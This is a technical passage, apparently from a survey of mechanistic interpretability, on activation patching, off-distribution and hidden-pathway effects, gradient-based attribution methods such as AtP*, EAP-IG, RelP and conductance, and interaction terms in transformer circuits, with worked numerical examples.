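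Li and Janson also acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value, because every possible activation conveys something definite about the prompt. The fitted constant may switch on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, though Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks because many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The best constants for a circuit depend on what the circuit excludes, so a program like ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, would have to fit new constants at every step.

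Matched counterfactuals are the most precise choice for a question about one detail of the prompt, such as which name occurs twice. But the two prompts have to line up token by token, and for many behaviours nobody can construct such pairs. In those cases, optimal ablation is the better measure of lost information, and mean ablation is an approximation that takes less compute. Researchers should state which replacement they used when they report a score, partly because the same circuit can look more or less faithful depending on what replaces the activations outside it.

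### Activations the model never produces

Any of these replacements can put the model into an internal state that no prompt would produce. The change in output may then show how the model reacts to an abnormal state rather than how it normally finds the answer. Li and Janson consider it unrealistic to rule out all such states. A neuron's value is usually predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so changing almost any activation creates a combination that never occurs naturally. A natural activation can also give misleading results if it makes the model treat one prompt as another.

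Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* how easily patching creates unnatural activations. Suppose a component's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. A patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that every convex shape has this problem except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

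To measure the divergence in real models, Grant and colleagues collected natural activations and the activations an intervention produced to imitate them. They calculated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they used the distance between two sets of natural activations. They also calculated the local PCA distance, which is the distance from a single patched activation to a flat surface fitted to a group of neighbouring natural activations. The surface spans the directions that explain at least 95% of the variation in that group.

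Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to measure how far three methods move activations from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of prompts. Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions in activation space until patching along them produces the answers that a hypothesis predicts. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless.

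Divergence is harmless to a claim about the model's output if it doesn't change the result of later computation. When a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, a change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. The same applies to a nonlinear computation that gives the same result with and without v for all the activations under study. Suppose a later layer's result depends only on whether a certain number is positive. Changing that number from 5 to 2 doesn't affect the result, even if 2 never naturally occurs alongside the neighbouring values. The change could still matter for a claim about individual steps inside the layer.

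Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. They construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. Mean-difference patching turns both kinds of B into A, apparently with complete success:

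| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, kind 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, kind 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, kind 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unit 3 is inactive on every natural input, but it alone produces the "A" for the first kind of B. When the researchers move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the sum returns to 0 and the patch no longer succeeds.

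Some effects of a hidden pathway show up only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch still gives "A" when a separate context value is low. Once that value exceeds 0.75, the patched network gives a third class, "C", which the unpatched network would not give at that context value. An experiment that used only low context values would not show this change.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training for the distance between a patched activation and the average of the natural activations it should resemble. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the method's accuracy. However, the penalty reduces harmful and harmless divergence alike, and it does not rule out active hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling the two kinds of divergence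 apart.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, a researcher can replace only the part that lies along one direction v, of length 1:

patched activation = activation on B + (projection of A's activation on v − projection of B's activation on v) × v

A patch can replace the activation along only one direction, to test whether that direction carries a particular feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. This can happen when the direction combines two parts. One part varies with the feature but doesn't affect anything downstream. The other could affect the output but is dormant, which means that it hardly varies between prompts. Patching along the combined direction makes the dormant part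 vary with the feature, and this changes the output.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. Only the third number normally carries x to the output. Patching along the direction halfway between the axes of the first and second numbers, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as if the input had been replaced, although the third number is still 1 and the second is 2, when it is normally always 0.

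Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on indirect object sentences. The MLP block of layer 8 contributes little to the task, but it lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that use their signal about the repeated name's position. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in this block's neurons that makes the model behave as if the first two names had changed places. They then measured by how much each patch reduced the logit difference:

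| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction trained in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. If the trained direction carries the signal, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference, but most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the name's position.

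The result for the MLP block could also mean that the block contains two representations of the position that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible for real models because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. They also concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the three hidden numbers makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

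A 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice, according to Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about how strongly a successful subspace patch shows that the model uses the direction. The patch is reasonable evidence if hidden pathways are rare, but weak evidence if every intermediate MLP block offers one. In that case, the researcher needs to remove the disconnected part and test again. Either way, a successful patch shows that patching the direction is enough to control the behaviour, whatever the model normally does.

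This problem affects scores for whole components less, because patching the whole activation keeps its parts together. Patching the entire MLP block showed no sign of the effect that patching its trained direction produced.

### Detecting success through the wrong mechanism

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model succeed through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP block along one direction and stays at zero unless that value exceeds, by a margin, the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The model's answers to those prompts therefore stay the same, but an intervention can push the value over the threshold and activate the unit.

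The tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" → "are") and gendered pronouns ("The king from Paris said that" → "he"). An intervention at an earlier layer counted as successful if it made the model give the answer to the other prompt in the pair. Liu and Chen then switched the planted pathways off and repeated the run. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total.

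Some planted pathways acted through new units, and others through one or 64 existing neurons. In all these cases, at least some individual neurons left their normal range. The hardest version acted through 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen used these cases to test whether a detector can pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. They first tried the distance between the patched activation and the natural ones, including Grant and colleagues' local PCA distance. Their own detector, hidden-pathway contribution, looks at the later layers instead. It repeats the run while holding every later MLP neuron at the final position within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer:

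hidden-pathway contribution = loss of logit difference in favour of the answer / typical logit difference on natural prompts

A negative loss counts as zero. If an intervention gives a logit difference of 3.0 in favour of the new answer, the restricted run gives 0.5, and the typical difference is 2.5, the contribution is (3.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1. A more elaborate version first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones. This step can also reveal unnatural combinations.

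The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA distance of the patched activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
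| Hidden-pathway contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Version that also corrects combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The local PCA distance often did worse than guessing because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A patched activation can therefore look natural even when the model did not use its normal mechanism.

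The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look because, for the new units, holding neurons within their natural range almost amounts to switching off the planted pathway, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these cases as a sanity check. On the harder pathways, the elaborate version scored 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models but only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, so that problem remains open.

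When a researcher trains a direction instead of choosing one, the trained direction can rely on the planted pathways. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task with the more visible pathways present, they supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81–100% of its successes. On subject–verb agreement, this share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the pathway. In GPT-2 small, a training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning that training will find a hidden pathway if one is easier to use than the normal mechanism. They don't measure how often such pathways exist.

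Liu and Chen counted the successes with a hidden-pathway contribution above 1 in the models without planted pathways. The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for patches of the whole residual stream at one position, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS. They also ran a restricted DAS that could not use its ordinary direction or the main direction of variation in the activations. In Pythia-6.9B it still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of the 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the genuine signal extends over several directions, and they cite Wu and colleagues for this interpretation.

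In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of the restricted method's 154 successes on subject–verb agreement exceeded the threshold, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. Without planted pathways, Liu and Chen cannot confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism. The test may also overestimate the dependence if later layers compensate for the restriction.

The evidence so far favours Wu and colleagues on ordinary interventions, but only for pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. On the planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did so with every neuron in range.

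## Estimating importance with gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every node or edge on every prompt pair, so scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 500 prompt pairs would take more than 16 million runs. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the scores of all components at once.

### Attribution patching

The gradient of the output measure Y with respect to an activation is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which Y would change if that number changed slightly, including the effects through all later components. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the slopes for every activation in the model in one backward pass through the layers.

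Neel Nanda used these slopes in 2022 to approximate activation patching, and called the method attribution patching. Let Y depend on one component's activation while the model runs on the clean prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this dependence with a straight line through the clean point:

Y(corrupted activation) ≈ Y(clean activation) + (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

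The noising score is the clean output minus the patched output, so:

estimated noising score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the clean activation

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimate is 1.5 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.7.

Scoring all the components on one prompt pair takes a forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass from the clean run to get the gradients, however many components there are. For the 156 components of GPT-2 small and 500 prompt pairs, 500 backward passes replace 78,000 patched runs. To estimate denoising scores, the researcher takes the gradient from the corrupted run.

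The estimate is accurate only if Y changes roughly in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose the output is min(1, 2a), and a patch lowers a from 1 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is 1, but the estimate depends on where the researcher measures the slope:

| Gradient | Slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean point, a = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At the corrupted point, a = 0 | 2 | 2 |
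| Average over the path between them | 1 | 1 |

The output is saturated at the clean point, so small changes in a no longer affect it. Standard attribution patching would therefore assign 0 to a component that the whole output depends on.

KL divergence causes the same problem for every component. The clean run's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also 0. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy note this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and use measures such as the logit difference instead.

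### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and corrected for both in a variant called AtP\*. One is saturation in attention heads. The softmax that produces a head's attention weights is almost flat when one position gets nearly all the weight. That position's weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is how far its attention score exceeds the combined score of the other positions. Suppose a patch changes only that position's key and lowers s from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the slope at s = 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is only about 0.003.

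AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a patched query:

corrected estimate = sum over positions of (clean weight − patched weight) × gradient with respect to that weight

The correction takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

The other problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

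To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time dropping one layer by setting the gradient through its output to zero. This breaks up the cancellation if the indirect effect passes through that layer. The component's score is the sum of the absolute values of the L estimates, divided by L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. The component no longer looks negligible, although its score matches the true effect only by coincidence.

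Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They estimated every node's score, patched the nodes exactly in order from the highest estimate down, and counted the forward passes needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects. Exact patching corrects overestimates early because those nodes are near the top of the list, but it doesn't reach an underestimated node until much later. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which included patching nodes in random order, in random subsets and in blocks. AtP\* found important nodes that the plain version had ranked too low. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages.

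The evidence that cancellation causes the second kind of error is less complete. On a prompt about Barcelona's country, dropping layers corrected three especially severe underestimates for neurons in the largest model. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the errors. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

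Cancellation also varies between prompt pairs, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about whole layers, where patching makes larger changes that a straight line may not approximate well.

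They also propose a check for important nodes that the estimates still miss. The researcher sets aside the nodes with the highest estimates and patches random subsets of the rest. If a remaining node has a large effect, subsets that contain it should change the output differently, on average, from subsets that do not. The difference and its statistical uncertainty give an upper bound on the effect of any missed node, if the effects of nodes in a subset roughly add up. The tests measured how well the estimates rank nodes, not how accurately they predict the size of each effect, so a researcher who needs the size still has to measure it by patching the node.

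### Scoring edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to the edge from a component u to a later component v. The input of v is the sum of the earlier outputs, so patching the edge changes this input by the difference between u's clean and corrupted outputs:

estimated edge score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · gradient with respect to the input of v

The gradient at v's input is the same for every edge that ends there, so two forward passes and one backward pass are again enough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit.

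By the chain rule, the gradient at a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. The component's attribution score is therefore the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, including the edge to the logits. A component with two outgoing edges that score +2.0 and −1.9 scores 0.1 as a node, so edge scores can show opposing effects that cancel in the node score.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

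Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address saturation with integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score the inputs of a network. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on m blends of the two prompts' token embeddings:

blend k = corrupted embeddings + (k/m) × (clean embeddings − corrupted embeddings), for k = 1, …, m

It averages the gradient at v's input over the blends and multiplies the average by the difference between u's clean and corrupted outputs, as in EAP. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes six forward and five backward passes per prompt pair.

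In the example with output min(1, 2a), suppose a rises in step with the blend. The five values of a are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The slopes there are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 0.8. More steps would bring it closer to 1. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, since the gradient is generally not zero on the blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small, on six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, higher than that of EAP scores. However, EAP-IG was not consistently closer in the size of its estimates, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. Its advantage was mostly in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which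 the circuit needed to work.

The intermediate blends may not matter much. When Hanna and colleagues averaged only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, the resulting circuits were about as good on every task except subject–verb agreement. But the accuracy of this average depends on the shape of the curve. The exact effect is 1 for both min(1, 2a) and min(1, 4a), but the two slopes average 1 for the first curve and 2 for the second.

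A version by Samuel Marks and colleagues, also from 2024, blends activations instead of inputs. The prompt stays clean while a component's activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. If only one component is moved, multiplying its average gradient along the path by the total change in its activation gives the exact noising score, apart from the error due to using a finite number of steps. Blending the inputs does not guarantee this, because every component moves at once.

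To save time, Marks and colleagues move all the nodes in one sublayer together. The nodes' scores then add up to the effect of patching the whole sublayer, but each score may not be exact. They repeat this for every sublayer, because moving an earlier one would also change the activations in later ones. With five steps for each of the 12 attention and 12 MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small, this would take 120 forward and 120 backward passes per prompt pair. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower version performed about as well as their own.

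### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score backwards from the output and divides it among each layer's inputs. The rules for dividing the score are intended to keep the total the same from layer to layer. RelP treats several quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation. Like attribution patching, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

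The rule for activation functions shows how this can help. Many models use GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The curve has its lowest point near x = −0.75, so its slope there is almost zero. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant and uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 in place of the slope. Here are the effects on the function's output if the clean input is −0.75:

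| Corrupted input | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | −0.001 | −0.17 |
| 1 | −1.01 | −0.001 | −0.40 |

RelP is exact in the first row because GELU outputs 0 at an input of 0. In the second row it underestimates the effect but comes much closer than the gradient.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 indirect object prompt pairs in eight models. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

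The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. Holding the attention weights constant may be part of the reason, since no score can then reach a component through a later head's queries or keys. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit act through the queries of the name movers, so this rule would leave out their main effect. The result can also depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani found that component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had a mean Jaccard index (the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union) of only 0.23.

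### Conductance

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. This gives every step between the two prompts the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps and moves a long way during others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

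EAP-IG = total change in activation × average over steps of the gradient

conductance = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

Wu and colleagues use the name CEAP for conductance, an existing measure of a neuron's importance, when it is applied to edges. Each step still blends the inputs of the two prompts. As the number of steps grows, the sum approaches the integral of the gradient along the path that the activation itself follows.

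Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a component computes a = x², and the output is a². The output rises from 0 to 1, so the exact effect is 1. The gradient with respect to a is 2a, or 2x². EAP-IG averages this over x and gets 2/3, which it multiplies by a total change in a of 1. Conductance integrates 2a over a from 0 to 1 and gets 1. The two halves of the path show where the difference comes from:

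| Part of the path | Change in a | Contribution in EAP-IG | Contribution in conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.9375 |
| Whole path | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |

Three quarters of the change in *a* happens in the second half, where the gradient is larger, but EAP-IG weights the two halves equally.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. The property is defined for functions that are a sum of branches, each depending on its own activation. A scoring method has this property if one branch gets a higher absolute score than another exactly when patching it would change the output more. Conductance has it because a branch's score equals the change in the output that the branch causes.

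Integrated gradients can reverse the order. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample, the activation of one branch rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal parts of the path, but the output ignores the middle rise. The branch therefore changes the output by 2/3. Its average gradient is also 2/3, and multiplying this by the total rise of 5/3 gives a score of 10/9. A second branch changes the output by 1 and scores 1, so the less important branch ranks higher. (The proof in the paper leaves a factor of 1/3 out of both scores, but this doesn't affect their order.)

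The theorem does not cover components that interact. Suppose the output is a × b + 0.8c, and all three activations rise from 0 to 1 together. Noising a lowers the output by 1, and noising c lowers it by 0.8. But conductance divides the effect of a × b equally between a and b, so a scores 0.5 and c scores 0.8. Wu and colleagues argue that sums of branches are still informative, because the residual stream is a sum and a first-order approximation of any function has this form. But that approximation leaves out the interactions that cause the error in this example.

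To test whether better weighting makes circuits more stable, Wu and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. The tasks were indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and greater-than, in which a model completes the end year of an event so that it is later than the start year. For each task, they drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompt pairs from about 10,000, found a circuit of a given size from each sample, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each sentence template and used 200 steps for both methods.

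CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. High overlap could come from always choosing the same edges regardless of the task, but CEAP's circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's did, though not consistently better. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods calculate scores along a path where the whole model changes together, whereas testing a circuit holds the excluded edges at their corrupted activations. The test supports CEAP as the more stable method when there is enough compute for 200 steps, but it doesn't show whether the advantage remains with the five steps that Hanna and colleagues used.

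### Learned features

The same methods can score the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct forms an error term:

activation = constant + sum over features of (strength × direction) + error

Changing a feature's strength moves the activation along the feature's direction, so the chain rule gives an attribution score for each feature:

estimated feature score = (clean strength − corrupted strength) × (direction · gradient with respect to the activation)

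If a feature's strength is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient along its direction is 0.3, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. Most features are usually inactive on both prompts, so they score 0. The error can also have a score, as a separate node.

Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features using the version of integrated gradients over activations. Jafari and colleagues repeated this approach for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP produced feature circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using less computation. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues also worked with feature circuits in 2025.

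If the calculation includes the error term, the features and the error add up to the original activation, so the scores estimate importance in the original model. Leaving the error out creates a replacement model, which may compute its answer differently. In Jafari and colleagues' experiment, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

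A feature's score in a replacement model can be wrong even if the calculation is exact. Suppose a later component outputs min(4, a), where a feature and the error each contribute 3 to a. In the original model, a is 6, and removing the feature lowers the output from 4 to 3, an effect of 1. In a replacement model without the error, a is 3, and removing the feature lowers the output from 3 to 0, an effect of 3. To check the score, a researcher has to make the same change to the feature's contribution in the original model, leave the error in place, and rerun the later layers.

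## Components whose effect depends on other components

A component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction term, which is the component's noising score minus its denoising score, measures this dependence.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the interaction from four runs, one for each combination of a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted prompt. The invented example about Mary and John gives these logit differences:

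| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head at its clean activation | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Head at its corrupted activation | 2.9 | −2.5 |

The noising score is the difference between the rows in the first column, 0.6. The denoising score is the same difference in the second column, 1.5. The interaction is the first minus the second:

interaction = [Y(clean run) − Y(noising run)] − [Y(denoising run) − Y(corrupted run)]

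It follows that:

noising score = denoising score + interaction

In the example, 0.6 = 1.5 + (−0.9), so the head adds 0.9 less to the logit difference when the rest of the model is clean. Here is the same calculation for head a in the two-head toy model:

| Model output | Clean | Noising a | Denoising a | Corrupted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
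| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The interaction is negative when b can do a's job and positive when a needs b in order to have any effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising score the natural indirect effect and the denoising score the pure indirect effect. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the pure one. They regard the denoising score as the effect that flows only through the component, and the interaction as an addition to it under noising. But it is equally valid to write the denoising score as the noising score minus the interaction. Denoising also measures the component in one particular context, the corrupted prompt.

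### Why transformers produce interactions

An attention head reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. Later layers also receive the original stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer, which together Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the head's bypass. For an MLP block, the bypass is the stream that continues around it. Patching a component changes its output but not its bypass. Later layers process the sum of the two, and if they do so nonlinearly, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

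Suppose the head's output and the bypass are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the later layers square their sum. The clean run gives 4, the noising and denoising runs give 1 each, and the corrupted run gives 0, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If the clean values are 0.5, the four outputs are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the interaction falls to 0.5. If the later layers triple the sum, the interaction is 0 however far apart the clean and corrupted values are.

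The general formula has the same three ingredients:

interaction = change in the component × average curvature × change in the bypass

The changes are vectors, and the curvature is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers are almost linear between those activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

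Larger interactions can also make the two scores rank components differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each attention head's noising and denoising scores over many prompt pairs and calculated the rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order. For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. On indirect objects, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with unrelated names.

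Scores can disagree even when the prompts have similar wording. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year, but the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These correlations also give equal weight to every head, including the many with scores close to zero. A small difference in score can change the rank of those heads a lot, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that the scores disagree about the most important heads.

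Interactions are much rarer in models compiled with Tracr, a program that turns a short human-written algorithm into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions in 129 of them. In 99, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

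Tracr stores each variable of the algorithm in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when one operation combines the patched component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts. A method can therefore do well on compiled models even if it can't handle the interactions in trained ones.

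### AND and OR structure in a real circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the interaction of every head in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. The table gives one or two heads from each of several groups, with ranks out of 144 in brackets:

| Head | Group | Denoising score | Noising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
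| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

The name movers have negative interactions, like the heads in min(1, a + b). Head 9.6 is an extreme case. Restoring it on the corrupted prompt helps more than restoring any other head except 9.9, but corrupting it on the clean prompt slightly improves the answer. The induction, previous token and S-inhibition heads behave more like those in a × b. Their signals about the repeated name have almost no effect on the corrupted prompt, because the heads that normally use them are not in the right state.

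Negative name mover 10.7 also has a positive interaction, but it is not part of an AND gate in this sense. It harms the answer on both prompts, but less on the clean one. The sign of the interaction shows whether the context raises or lowers a component's effect, but components with the same sign can still have quite different roles. The denoising scores also varied widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of the mean.

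### Ablating several components together

The interaction above compares a component with the whole rest of the model. When researchers ablate two components together, a related term measures how much their effects depend on each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the cross-interaction:

joint effect of A and B = noising score of A + noising score of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction equals A's noising score with B corrupted minus its score with B clean. In the toy model with min(1, a + b), corrupting either head alone has no effect and corrupting both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. With a × b, corrupting either head or both lowers the output by 1, so it is −1. The interaction of a has the opposite sign in each case because it is the effect of a with b clean minus its effect with b corrupted.

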